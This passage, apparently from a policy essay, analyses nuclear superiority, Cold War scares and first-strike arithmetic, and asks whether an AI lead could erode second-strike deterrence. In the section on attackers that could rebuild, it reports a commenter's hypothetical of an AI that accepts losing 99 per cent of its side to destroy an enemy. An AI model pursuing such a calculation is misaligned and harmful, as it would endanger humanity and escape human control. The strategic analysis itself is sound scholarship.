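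The United States made clear it would not support a Soviet attack on China. China agreed to talks but feared a surprise strike, so it put its forces on alert and moved its leaders out of Beijing that October. The evidence does not show whether Moscow seriously intended to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

Preble and Ruiz include the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict among the cases that advocates of nuclear superiority cite as proof that it brings leverage. China gave some ground by agreeing to talks, but the Soviet Union had also massed a large conventional army on the border, and it is hard to tell whether the nuclear or the conventional threat mattered more. The talks did not settle the border dispute. China went on building weapons and improved its relations with the United States, which left the Soviet Union facing two hostile powers.

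### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Americans believed several times that they were the weaker side. In 1955 the Soviet Union displayed new long-range bombers at an air show near Moscow, reportedly flying the same aircraft past the crowd more than once. American analysts estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would build that many. High-altitude spy flights later revealed far fewer at Soviet airfields than the analysts had expected.

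The fear returned after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The rocket was also an intercontinental missile, so the launch showed that the Soviet Union had the technology. American analysts again confused what the Soviet Union could produce with what it was producing. The missile was bulky and slow to fuel, and Khrushchev chose to wait for better ones.

| Fear | American forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
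|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap | About 700 heavy bombers by 1959, forecast in 1956 | Between 100 and 200 |
| Missile gap | Up to 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, forecast in 1958 | A handful in 1961 and a few dozen in 1962 |

Kaysen assumed even fewer bombers in 1961, about 70. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental launchers. In September they cut the estimate to 10 to 25, largely because of photographs from the first spy satellites.

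Good satellite pictures corrected the error, which supports the idea that better sensors would give a leader more confidence. But finding that a rival has about 20 missiles instead of 500 is much easier than proving that it does not have 21. Power, who would have commanded most of the attack, also did not accept the lower estimate when he heard it.

Mistaken fears of a Soviet lead in bombers, and later in missiles, led the United States to build more weapons and helped give it real superiority. Congress paid for extra bombers, and the government sped up production of submarine and silo missiles. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and he kept building after learning that the United States was ahead. Olav Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994) sums up American nuclear policy during the Cold War as "a continuous search for superiority".

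### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s a group of American strategists argued that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy nearly all the American missiles in silos. Paul Nitze, who had led the writing of *NSC 68*, was among the most prominent. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, its largest missiles, and each could carry ten accurate warheads. That gave it about 3,080 warheads, enough to aim two at each of the 1,054 American silos and have nearly a thousand left over.

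Nitze thought a Soviet first strike could give Moscow an advantage even if the American submarines survived. Their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so a president could retaliate only against cities and other soft targets. The Soviet Union would then use its remaining missiles on American cities. Nitze feared that a president in that position might give in, or that Moscow might win concessions in a crisis without attacking, because both sides could foresee this outcome.

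The calculation depended heavily on how accurate the Soviet warheads were. Analysts commonly estimate the chance that one warhead destroys a silo as

*1 − 0.5^((r ÷ c)²)*,

where *r* is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo and *c* is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If *r* is 1.3 times *c*, each warhead has a 69 per cent chance. Two warheads per silo would leave about 100 of the 1,054 silos intact. If the warheads typically miss by a third more, each has only a 48 per cent chance, and about 280 silos survive.

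In 1985, press reports said the CIA had lowered its estimate of the accuracy of another Soviet missile, the SS-19, by about a third. The physicist Pavel Podvig later examined the papers of a Soviet defence official and found that Soviet missiles of that period were not accurate enough for the attack Nitze had described. He also found no sign in the papers that Soviet planners were aiming for such a capability.

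A bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, had already questioned the fear in 1983. It accepted that the silos were becoming vulnerable but pointed out that an attacker could not hit silos and bomber bases at once without giving one of them warning. The submarines at sea would survive in any case.

While politicians debated whether American silos were vulnerable, the US Navy was secretly tracking Soviet missile submarines, so the Soviet Union probably had more reason than the United States to fear a first strike.

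### Missile defence and the war scare of 1983

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced research into a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". Reagan said he wanted to protect people from attack and suggested sharing the technology with Moscow, but the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it a bid to disarm the Soviet Union. His suspicion had some logic, since even a weak defence could help a state that struck first.

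The United States had no such advantage. The Initiative cost about $30 billion before it ended in 1993, and it never deployed a working defence against long-range missiles. In 1985 Nitze, by then one of Reagan's advisers, said that any system had to be able to survive an attack, and that adding defences had to cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome them. None of the proposed systems met both conditions.

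Soviet scientists told their government that it could counter the system more cheaply by adding missiles and decoys than by building a defence of its own. Moscow approved research into countermeasures but never deployed most of them. The Initiative still affected arms control talks, even though the system hadn't been built. At a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on huge cuts to their arsenals. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine the American research to laboratories and Reagan refused.

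The Soviet Union had begun looking for signs of an American first strike before Reagan's speech. In 1981 its intelligence services started an operation called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad reported on signs such as lights left on late in government offices and the amount of blood in blood banks. Their superiors had asked for alarming signs, so the officers had a reason to report them even if they did not believe them.

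RYaN also used a computer model that scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. According to a 1990 review for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet analysts felt safe at 60 per cent and considered 40 per cent dangerously low. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45 per cent. The model made a gradual economic and technological decline look like a growing risk of attack. A state that relied on AI to assess its position could make the same mistake.

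In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and later that month Stanislav Petrov received a false warning of American missiles. In November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which commanders practised asking for permission to use nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert and reportedly loaded nuclear bombs onto a few of them. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

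Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The 1990 review concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and it praised Perroots for acting on instinct. But American intelligence had concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect war. Sceptical historians point out that senior Soviet officers later remembered little about the exercise, and that the Politburo's records show no sign of alarm about it.

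The alert was real, and some Soviet intelligence officers were worried, but the evidence that the top leaders thought an attack was imminent is much weaker. Many Soviet military records are still secret, though, and officers who had come close to a terrible mistake might not have wanted to admit it.

The scare seems to have changed Reagan's mind about how the Soviet Union saw him. In his diary that November, he wrote that Soviet leaders might genuinely fear an American attack. As Preble and Ruiz note, he told Congress in January 1984 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

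The fact that nobody used a nuclear weapon in these episodes does not show that the danger was always under control. One participant in the forum discussion of the American monopoly argues that von Neumann's advice looks much better if the Cold War had a 90 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war and the world was lucky than if mutual deterrence made peace nearly certain. We cannot tell which is right from the peaceful outcome alone. The actions of Arkhipov and Petrov suggest that luck played some part, though other people or safeguards might have prevented nuclear use if the two men had acted differently.

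### The claim of American nuclear primacy

In 2006 Lieber and Press argued that the United States had regained, or would soon regain, the ability to disarm Russia. American weapons had become more accurate after the Cold War, while Russia had retired many missiles, seldom sent its submarines on patrol and had gaps in its warning system. Their main evidence was the model of a surprise attack discussed earlier. Preble and Ruiz point out that Lieber and Press presented American "nuclear primacy" as an observation and did not recommend it. Lieber and Press also warned that a rival that feared a first strike might do something rash. By 2020 they were arguing more openly that states were rational to compete for nuclear advantages.

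The reaction in Moscow was angry. Yegor Gaidar, a former Russian prime minister, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the article had an explosive effect there, partly because Russians assumed that it reflected official thinking. The American government denied that it did. Peter Flory, a senior Pentagon official, replied in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States was not seeking a first-strike capability and had been cutting its arsenal.

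Critics also disputed the model. In the same exchange, Podvig doubted that gaps in Russia's warning system would give American leaders enough confidence to attack. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, argued that preparations for such a large strike would be hard to hide and that Russia could put more of its forces on alert. Lieber and Press had assumed complete surprise against forces at peacetime readiness, and they accepted that an alerted Russia would be much harder to disarm.

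Nobody outside government could fully check the claim that the United States could disarm Russia in a first strike, and nobody inside could test it. The United States did not behave as though it could attack Russia safely. When Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, Washington protested and sent aid but did not threaten war. That restraint may mean that the United States never had this ability. It could equally mean that a good chance of disarming Russia was of little use to a president who did not want a nuclear war over Georgia.

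Russia put its first mobile Topol-M missiles into service in December 2006. Over the following years it replaced much of its old Soviet force and sent its submarines to sea more often. It had planned much of this before the article appeared, so the article cannot have been the main cause. Russia had several years to reduce whatever advantage the United States had in 2006, and it did so with types of missiles and submarines it already knew how to build.

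## How certain would an attacker have to be, and what could it gain?

Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of them. Three would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be only about 5 per cent. If each weapon's fate is independent of the others, the chance of destroying all *n* of them is

*pⁿ*,

where *p* is the chance of destroying each one. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 300, *p* would have to be about 99.98 per cent. The attack could then afford to fail against only one weapon in about 5,800, instead of one in 100.

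If missile defences then stopped 90 per cent of the surviving weapons, each of the original 300 would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, and the chance that none did would rise to about 74 per cent.

The two middle columns of this table assume that the attack has a 99 per cent chance against each weapon.

| Weapons | Chance that none survives | Chance that none gets past defences that stop 90% | Success rate needed per weapon for a 95% chance that none survives |
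|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55% | 94% | 99.91% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 99.98% |
| 1,600 | about 1 in 10 million | 20% | 99.997% |

The first and last rows roughly match North Korea's arsenal and Russia's missile warheads. The attacker's odds are much better against the small arsenal, but a 6 per cent chance of losing a city is still high for a war it could choose not to start. Outsiders also don't know exactly how many weapons North Korea has, and an attack would probably miss any that the attacker didn't know about.

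### Weapons that survive together

In practice the weapons' fates would be correlated. Suppose the 300 weapons are in ten groups of 30, each with its own method of hiding, and the attack destroys either all of a group or none of it. If it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each group, the chance of complete success is about 90 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent above. Three weapons still survive on average, but there is about a one-in-ten chance that 30 or more survive. If 30 were launched, defences that stopped 90 per cent of them would let three through.

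Submarines are the clearest case. If a rival has eight at sea and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of sinking each one, there is about a one-in-13 chance that at least one escapes. If that submarine carries 80 to 100 warheads, eight to ten could get through even defences that stop 90 per cent of them. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a submarine could carry as many as 200.

The attacker's estimates may also be wrong. If planners calculate a 95 per cent chance of complete success, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they have overlooked something that would let at least one weapon survive, the true figure is no more than about 86 per cent. Better attacking weapons would barely raise that figure, because most of the remaining risk comes from what the planners don't know.

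### Can simulation replace a rehearsal?

Engineers usually learn how reliable a system is by testing it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 5,800 attempts, they would need about 17,500 tests without a failure. Even showing a 99 per cent success rate with the same confidence would take about 300.

An attacker could test many parts of a disarming strike separately, by firing missiles on a test range, practising finding its own submarines, and secretly following its rival's. But it could not test all the parts together against the rival's real forces. Winter-Levy says that even a trial cyberattack might look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to practise on a model of its rival's command system, which would only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of that closely guarded network.

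The attacker could still learn something about what it had missed. It would probably know how many submarines its rival had built, so it would notice if it could account for only seven out of eight. For mobile launchers, it could compare the results of two independent search methods. If each found 90 launchers, and 81 of those were found by both, there would probably be about 100 in total, and the two methods together would have found 99. But a launcher that one method missed might well be missed by the other, and the estimate would then be too low.

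Advanced AI could run millions of simulated attacks, with another AI playing the rival and looking for ways to survive. This could expose flaws that human planners would never find. The United States already trusts simulations on some nuclear matters. It has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992 and relies on computer models and smaller experiments to judge whether its warheads still work.

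But those models draw on data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, and a rival, unlike a warhead, tries to mislead the people studying it. If every simulation assumed that the rival had 100 launchers when it had 110, running a million of them would not correct the error. AI could help work out the true number from intelligence reports, but only if the reports contained enough evidence.

A leader might trust the AI anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes three stages in people's trust of a new technology. At first they trust it too much. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. He cites an experiment in which people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without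 one. Those with the aid missed events it hadn't pointed out, and followed its advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Leaders would gain no experience of disarming strikes, so they might never learn how far to trust an AI's advice about one. Horowitz expects an attacker to "think twice", because so much could go wrong. That seems likely for a cautious government, but his own account of overtrust gives some reason to worry about an incautious one. An AI that had correctly predicted the course of several conventional wars might be very persuasive, even though those wars revealed little about the rival's nuclear procedures.

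### How much risk is too much?

The certainty a leader needs depends on the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of a fully successful attack and *L* the loss if the rival retaliates, both compared with not attacking. A leader who weighed only these two things would attack if the chance of retaliation was below

*B ÷ (B + L)*.

If retaliation would be 20 times as bad as victory would be good, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 5 per cent. An attack on 300 weapons with the defences described above would leave a 26 per cent chance of retaliation. A leader would accept that risk only if the loss from retaliation was less than about three times the benefit of victory.

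A leader who expects to lose everything by waiting has more to gain from attacking and less to lose. Some people in AI policy expect governments to see a rival's superintelligence as that kind of threat. Winter-Levy doubts that they would fear it as vividly as they fear retaliation, since people know what a nuclear war would look like but not what life would be like if another state won the race to build advanced AI.

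Success might also bring less than the attacker hoped. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and over the Taliban in Afghanistan, and lost both wars. An attacker that had disarmed its rival could threaten that rival with nuclear weapons, but would still have to govern it or persuade its people to obey. It would also face the other nuclear powers, which would have just seen it carry out an unprovoked nuclear attack and might put their own forces on high alert.

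### Is it worth destroying most of an arsenal?

Under American strategy, an attack can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent retaliation. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, Acton and Panda (2026) report that American war plans include the option of pre-emptive strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces, command system and political leaders, to limit damage to the United States and its allies if deterrence fails. They also report that Russia is the only other nuclear-armed state to have pursued counterforce capabilities.

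Alliances are a large part of the reason. The United States has promised to defend more than thirty countries, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Supporters of damage limitation think Estonia, for example, will believe this promise only if Washington thinks it could survive the war that might follow. They also think an enemy will take American threats more seriously if it expects the United States to suffer less in a war.

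Critics argue that the United States could not meaningfully limit the damage from a war with Russia or China, and perhaps not even from one with North Korea. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of a large arsenal, the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. Trying to acquire the ability to limit damage also gives rivals a reason to build more weapons. Critics say the allies' doubts come mainly from mistrust of American leaders, which a bigger arsenal would not fix.

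Damage limitation also takes a lot of warheads, because planners generally assign two to each missile silo. The United States wants to make 80 plutonium warhead cores a year, but its one working production site has recently made fewer than ten a year. In some years of the Cold War, it made between one and two thousand. A large industrial lead could remove this bottleneck. It might therefore help more with damage limitation than with a perfect disarming strike, where the main obstacle is finding the last few weapons.

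Acton and Panda do not try to settle the dispute, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in more than eighty years and there have been few crises in which anyone plausibly might have. Winter-Levy says that how much damage is unacceptable is a political question rather than a technological one, and that the answer would depend on the leader and the stakes.

The decision to attack also depends heavily on whether the leader thinks war is coming anyway. In peacetime, a leader who attacks may lose two cities in a war that need not have happened. In a crisis, the leader may compare losing two cities after striking first with losing twenty if the enemy strikes first. Someone who cared only about the expected number of cities lost would strike first once an enemy attack seemed more than 10 per cent likely. No real leader would decide on that basis alone, but the calculation shows how an ability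 to limit damage could make a false alarm more dangerous. The enemy can make the same calculation, and may fire before it loses its weapons.

### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

An attacker might hope to gain from its advantage without firing. Scholars have long disagreed about whether nuclear superiority (a larger arsenal) or greater resolve decides who wins a crisis. Kroenig (2013) argues that superiority increases resolve, because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one.

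Suppose each side values the issue in dispute at 1 unit, and a nuclear war would do 20 units of harm to the stronger side and 100 to the weaker side. The stronger side should accept up to a 5 per cent risk of war and the weaker side only 1 per cent, so the weaker side should give way first. But if the issue matters ten times as much to the weaker side, it should accept up to a 10 per cent risk, which gives it the advantage.

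In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig tested the theory on 52 "crisis dyads", pairs of nuclear-armed states facing each other in a crisis. He found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its aims, even after he allowed for conventional military strength and the possibility that states choose their crises carefully. He also found some evidence that political stakes matter. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter that also uses 52 pairs, estimates that the superior state was more than ten times as likely as its opponent to achieve its basic goals.

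In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found no comparable benefit. They studied more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state used a military threat to demand that another change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that such demands work best when the threatening state could simply seize what it wants, or could carry out its threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are of little use for taking territory, and using them would bring severe harm to the state that used them.

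The two studies measured different things. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones in crises between nuclear powers. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, and many of the targets in their data had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig could also count it as a success when a state kept what it already had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at attempts to make another state change course.

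Kroenig's dataset is also small. Its 52 observations count each pair of states twice, once from each side, so there are only 26 separate pairs, and several of these come from the same crisis. Changing the recorded winner in a few crises could change the result. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, is less clearly an American victory if one counts the secret withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey.

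Sechser and Fuhrmann answered Kroenig's criticisms on a political science blog in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013). *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues instead that the results conflict because nuclear crises do not all follow the same logic, which makes a study's findings depend heavily on which crises it includes and how it classifies them.

The title of a paper by three Harvard researchers, *Survivability Not Superiority*, suggests another answer. If crises depend on whether a state's weapons would survive an attack, rather than on how many it has, then past numerical advantages are a poor guide to what AI might bring. A leader in AI that made a rival doubt its own ability to retaliate could gain much more leverage than a state that merely had more warheads. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarises a long theoretical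 tradition which holds that numbers stop mattering when both sides can retaliate, but it also notes that states have still kept trying to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages.

If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, an AI leader might gain more from conventional forces than from nuclear ones. If it could seize a disputed island quickly and with few losses, a threat to do so would meet both their conditions.

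### Would a government be willing to do it?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that moral revulsion has helped keep American leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945. The United States did not use them against North Vietnam or, later, Iraq, although neither had any. American restraint from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons, may be another example. Sceptics reply that nuclear weapons would have had limited military value in these wars, and that using them would have set a dangerous precedent.

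Surveys suggest that the public's revulsion at nuclear strikes is weaker than many people assume. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started. A majority approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians in an Iranian city to save 20,000 American soldiers. Answering a survey is much easier than giving the order, and the imaginary Iran could not strike back with nuclear weapons. But the result makes it risky to assume public opinion would stop a leader who seemed to have a safe way to win.

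The taboo might also matter less if the attacker used other weapons. Hacking, conventional missiles or swarms of small drones would not break it, even if aimed at nuclear forces. Low-yield nuclear weapons are a harder case. They would kill far fewer people than larger ones, but the attacker would still be the first state to use nuclear weapons in war since Nagasaki.

Even an attack that prevented all retaliation could harm the attacker and its allies. An attacker might detonate nuclear weapons at or near the ground to destroy missile silos, and such explosions suck up soil and turn it into radioactive fallout. Winds in the region blow mostly from west to east, so some of the fallout from an attack on China could reach South Korea and Japan, both American allies.

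The effect on the climate would depend mainly on how much burned. Fires in cities could lift soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. In 2022 Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could die, mostly of hunger, after a war between the United States and Russia. Other scientists, including a group at Los Alamos, have calculated that much less soot would rise high enough to last.

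Those estimates assume that cities burn. An attack on silos in deserts and grassland would produce much less soot, and using low-yield weapons would reduce it further. But naval bases, airfields and command posts are often near cities. The attacker would have to trust its climate models as well as its weapons, because if the models were badly wrong, its own harvests could fail.

### Coercion in small steps

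A leading state could instead try to weaken its rival so gradually that no single step would justify nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this "salami-slicing" and gives the example of Taiwan. The United States would use its lead in AI to build overwhelming conventional forces, while propaganda persuaded China's elite that China could not win a war over the island. Deniable attacks on Chinese industry and research could meanwhile widen the US lead.

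Nuclear weapons have been a poor defence against limited losses. Acton and Panda point out that Russia threatened to use them to protect the Ukrainian territory it had annexed, but Ukraine kept fighting for that territory and seized some land in Russia's Kursk region. If a much weaker state without nuclear weapons could do this, a far stronger one might go further. But Russia may have felt able to hold back because Ukraine could not threaten its survival. The same move by the United States could have looked like the start of a much more serious attack.

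The essay accepts that no one can reliably predict where the nuclear threshold lies. A leader's decision could depend on domestic politics or personal honour, and a minor provocation might set off a violent response. The risk also adds up over successive steps. If each of 20 steps had a 2 per cent chance of provoking nuclear use, the chance over all 20 would be about 33 per cent. Later steps would probably be more dangerous than earlier ones, because the rival would have less left to lose.

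AI might help the leading state predict how its rival would react, or manipulate the rival's decision-makers. The essay tentatively predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on people without AI advice of their own. It suggests that leaders with such advice could resist, because they would trust their own systems, which could help them recognise the truth.

Outgrowing a rival would be safer than any of this, because it gives the rival no single act to retaliate against. According to the essay, Russia is especially exposed, since it has little ability to compete in AI and could be left with nuclear weapons as its only source of influence. The essay compares this with the Soviet Union, which collapsed after a long and expensive arms race without losing a war to the United States. But the Soviet collapse had other causes too, and Russia inherited the nuclear arsenal and can still deter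 an attack with it.

### Attackers that could rebuild

Deterrence calculations assume that the attacker cares a great deal about losing its cities. A commenter on the essay objects that an AI might not. Its hardware could be spread over many places, and backups could replace copies lost in a nuclear attack. Such an AI might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if its enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild unopposed.

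The essay's writer largely agrees, and replies that the lead an attacker needs depends on what it values. An attacker that cares mostly about the distant future, can rebuild easily or doesn't mind risk could act on a much smaller advantage than a democracy that wants to protect its people would need. Similarly, the leaders of a human government whose economy no longer needed human workers might become more willing to risk civilians' lives. The writer thinks they would be more likely to take greater risks in disputes than to start a nuclear war deliberately.

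It is uncertain how fast the attacker could recover. Even if its output doubled every year, growing back from 1 per cent would take nearly seven years, assuming the surviving 1 per cent included some of everything the economy needed. If the attack had destroyed all the factories that make advanced chips, the AI's backups would be safe, but there might be few computers to run them on. Other nuclear powers might also have survived the war undamaged and could oppose the attacker.

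Human leaders have claimed to be indifferent to such losses before. In 1957 Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that even if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and socialism would triumph. Yet when China feared a Soviet attack in 1969, his government agreed to talks and moved its leaders out of the capital.

A retaliating state can also change its targets. If the attacker cared more about its computers than its people, the retaliating state could aim its surviving missiles at data centres, chip factories and power stations, which are expensive, hard to hide and slow to replace.

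## Could the threatened states adapt in time?

Russia had several years after 2006 to repair the weaknesses that Lieber and Press described, and nobody attacked it in the meantime. A state that fell far behind in AI might have less time, because the leading state could produce a new threat before its rival had dealt with the last one.

Suppose the leader needs *L* years to turn an idea into working hardware. The rival takes *d* years to notice and decide what to do, and another *R* years to put its response in place. The rival's deterrent is then exposed for

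*d + R − L*

years. A negative answer means that the response is ready first. If the leader needs five years to build a fleet of radar satellites and the rival notices after one, decoys that take two years will be ready two years early. New submarines that take 11 years would leave the rival exposed for seven.

A lead in AI could shorten *L* without shortening *R*. If the leader finished its satellites in one year and the rival noticed after six months, even the decoys would be 18 months late.

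### How long the hardware takes

The submarine and warhead times at the top and bottom of this table come from *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

| Hardware | What happened, or is planned | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First Columbia-class missile submarine | Construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031 | 11 years |
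| America's first missile submarines | The Navy commissioned 41 between December 1959 and April 1967 | just over 7 years |
| Minuteman silo missiles | Silo construction began in 1961, and the thousandth missile was ready in 1967 | about 6 years |
| China's new silos | About 320 in three fields, begun around 2020 | about 3 years |
| Starlink satellites | SpaceX launched the first 1,000 between May 2019 and January 2021 | 20 months |
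| Refurbished American warheads | Even modest changes go through a long programme | about 10 years |

The 1960s figures show that no physical limit makes a submarine take 11 years to build. Those early boats were smaller and simpler, though, and builders made the first by lengthening an attack submarine already under construction. The government also gave the work priority over almost everything else. The United States now has only two shipyards that build nuclear submarines, and both are short of skilled workers. AI could speed up design, planning and inspection, but someone would still have to train welders or build robots to replace them.

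Satellites would probably be the easiest to speed up, because a factory can make thousands of the same model. Silos are mostly digging and concrete, which China has already shown it can do quickly. Mobile launchers and decoys have a lot in common with ordinary heavy trucks, so a country with a large vehicle industry has a head start. Submarines, the hiding side's best protection, are slower to build than the searching side's satellites, but the hiding side also has some fast options on land.

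Generous and colleagues write that defence planning depends on how long weapons take to build and how fast science progresses. Planners assume that science will move slowly enough for a submarine to stay useful until late in the century. As evidence that AI is undermining this assumption, Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that ran 45,000 times faster than older methods, a gain that would have taken about 23 years with computers doubling in speed every 18 months. AI also proposed nearly 400,000 new stable materials, about 160 years' worth at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year.

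These were real surprises, but neither is a finished weapon. The weather model learned from decades of observations and older simulations, and most of the materials exist only as predictions. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even if AI had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to settle thousands of small choices about making and using it. People in organisations disagree about such choices and keep information to themselves. Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can remove these delays.

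### What the rival would see coming

A threatened state could observe much of the work needed to disarm it. Ground radars can count satellites as they go up. Interceptors need flight tests, and thousands of underwater drones need factories, ports and support ships. A large programme would give years of warning, though the threatened state might misjudge its purpose.

A leading state might give its rival no warning if it only got better at analyzing information it had already collected. It may have years of satellite pictures, underwater recordings and intercepted signals that its analysts have never fully understood. If new software found a pattern in them, the rival would have no new equipment to photograph and might need spies to find out. In the 1970s, Moscow learned how well the US Navy could hear its submarines partly from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who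 was selling it secrets.

Generous and colleagues think AI suits problems where answers are easy to check. They estimate that half a dozen experts might spend a year and a million dollars on one unlikely idea for breaking a code, while an AI could generate and test a thousand such ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At roughly 30 cents an idea, the search could be worthwhile even if each idea were a million times less likely to succeed than the experts' idea. They include methods for identifying underwater vehicles in this class of problem. But a navy can easily check such a method only against submarines whose positions it knows, which are mostly its own.

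Old data also cannot show where a launcher is tonight, though it is more likely to reveal habits, such as a favourite hiding place or the route a submarine takes out of port. A state can protect itself by making these choices at random, even if it doesn't know that its rival has discovered a pattern. Fearon points out that no AI can predict a choice a commander makes by tossing a coin in private. If a launcher crew picks at random from 50 sites every night, the attacker has to watch or bomb all 50, however well it understands the crew's past behaviour.

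### What a threatened state could do

The costs and speeds below are rough, and they assume a state that already has nuclear forces and some industry.

| Response | Cost | Speed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put stored warheads on existing missiles | low | months to a few years | the leader does the same |
| Build more missiles and silos | high | three years or more | an arms race |
| Add decoys, disperse and move at random | low to moderate | days to two years | a sudden dispersal may look like preparation for war |
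| Launch on warning | moderate, mostly for sensors | years for sensors, days for new orders | firing because of a false alarm |
| Delegate or automate launch | low | days to months | a mistaken or unauthorised launch |
| Attack the leader's satellites | low to moderate | hours, if the weapons exist | it may look like the start of a nuclear attack |
| Sabotage the leader's AI projects | varies widely | days to months | retaliation and war |
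| Negotiate a treaty | low | one to several years | undetected cheating |

Extra warheads help only if whatever carries them survives an attack. Doubling the number on each silo missile gives the attacker a better target, so submarines are a better place for the extra warheads. American submarine missiles now carry four or five warheads each but can hold eight, so a boat with 20 missiles could carry 160. One surviving submarine could then do nearly twice as much damage, and the Navy could make the change as boats came into port.

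Generous and colleagues doubt that a state can keep modifying old systems fast enough. They think it is safer to prepare several different ways of retaliating, so that no single discovery defeats them all. The United States has developed weapons it chose not to deploy, and the researchers expect AI to suggest more options. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

If the oceans became transparent, a state could also move its missile submarines to large lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, according to a suggestion Fearon passes on. Enemy submarine hunters could not reach them there. Today's submarines could not get to these lakes by water, so a navy would have to build new submarines on the shore. The lakes are also small enough to search quickly. At the rate Fetter and Sankaran use for the open ocean, three aerial drones could scan all of Lake Superior once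 a day. The submarines would be safe only if air defences kept the drones away.

Fearon adds that a state facing a near-perfect missile shield could place nuclear weapons near its rival's cities in advance. If the rival discovered them, it would probably suspect a surprise attack and might strike first.

The risk of launch on warning accumulates for as long as the policy lasts. If the chance of a false alarm leading to a launch were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance over 30 years would be about 3 per cent. A government that feared an attack might accept that risk, and then find it hard to abandon the policy after the fear had passed.

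AI could make warning of an attack more or less reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz notes that a program that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. But the program would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to train it on. Officers who trusted it too much might not question a false alarm the way Stanislav Petrov did.

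A government could delegate launch authority within a few days by issuing new instructions. This would protect it against an attack on its leaders, and the Soviet Union partly automated such delegation with its Perimeter system. But delegation also leaves the decision to people, or machines, that know less than the leadership does. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. A government would find such a commitment hardest to keep if it thought its leaders might be dead within minutes.

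A threatened state could attack the leader's satellites to stop it from tracking mobile launchers during a crisis. Jamming might do this temporarily, without destroying anything. But the leader would have only minutes to judge whether its rival wanted to protect its launchers or fire them, and it might attack before its information on their locations went out of date.

A state that lost faith in its nuclear weapons might also turn to biological or chemical weapons, which would be harder to control and could kill its own people.

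### Sabotage before the lead becomes a weapon

A threatened state might try to slow the leader's AI before it produces any new weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that bids aggressively for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

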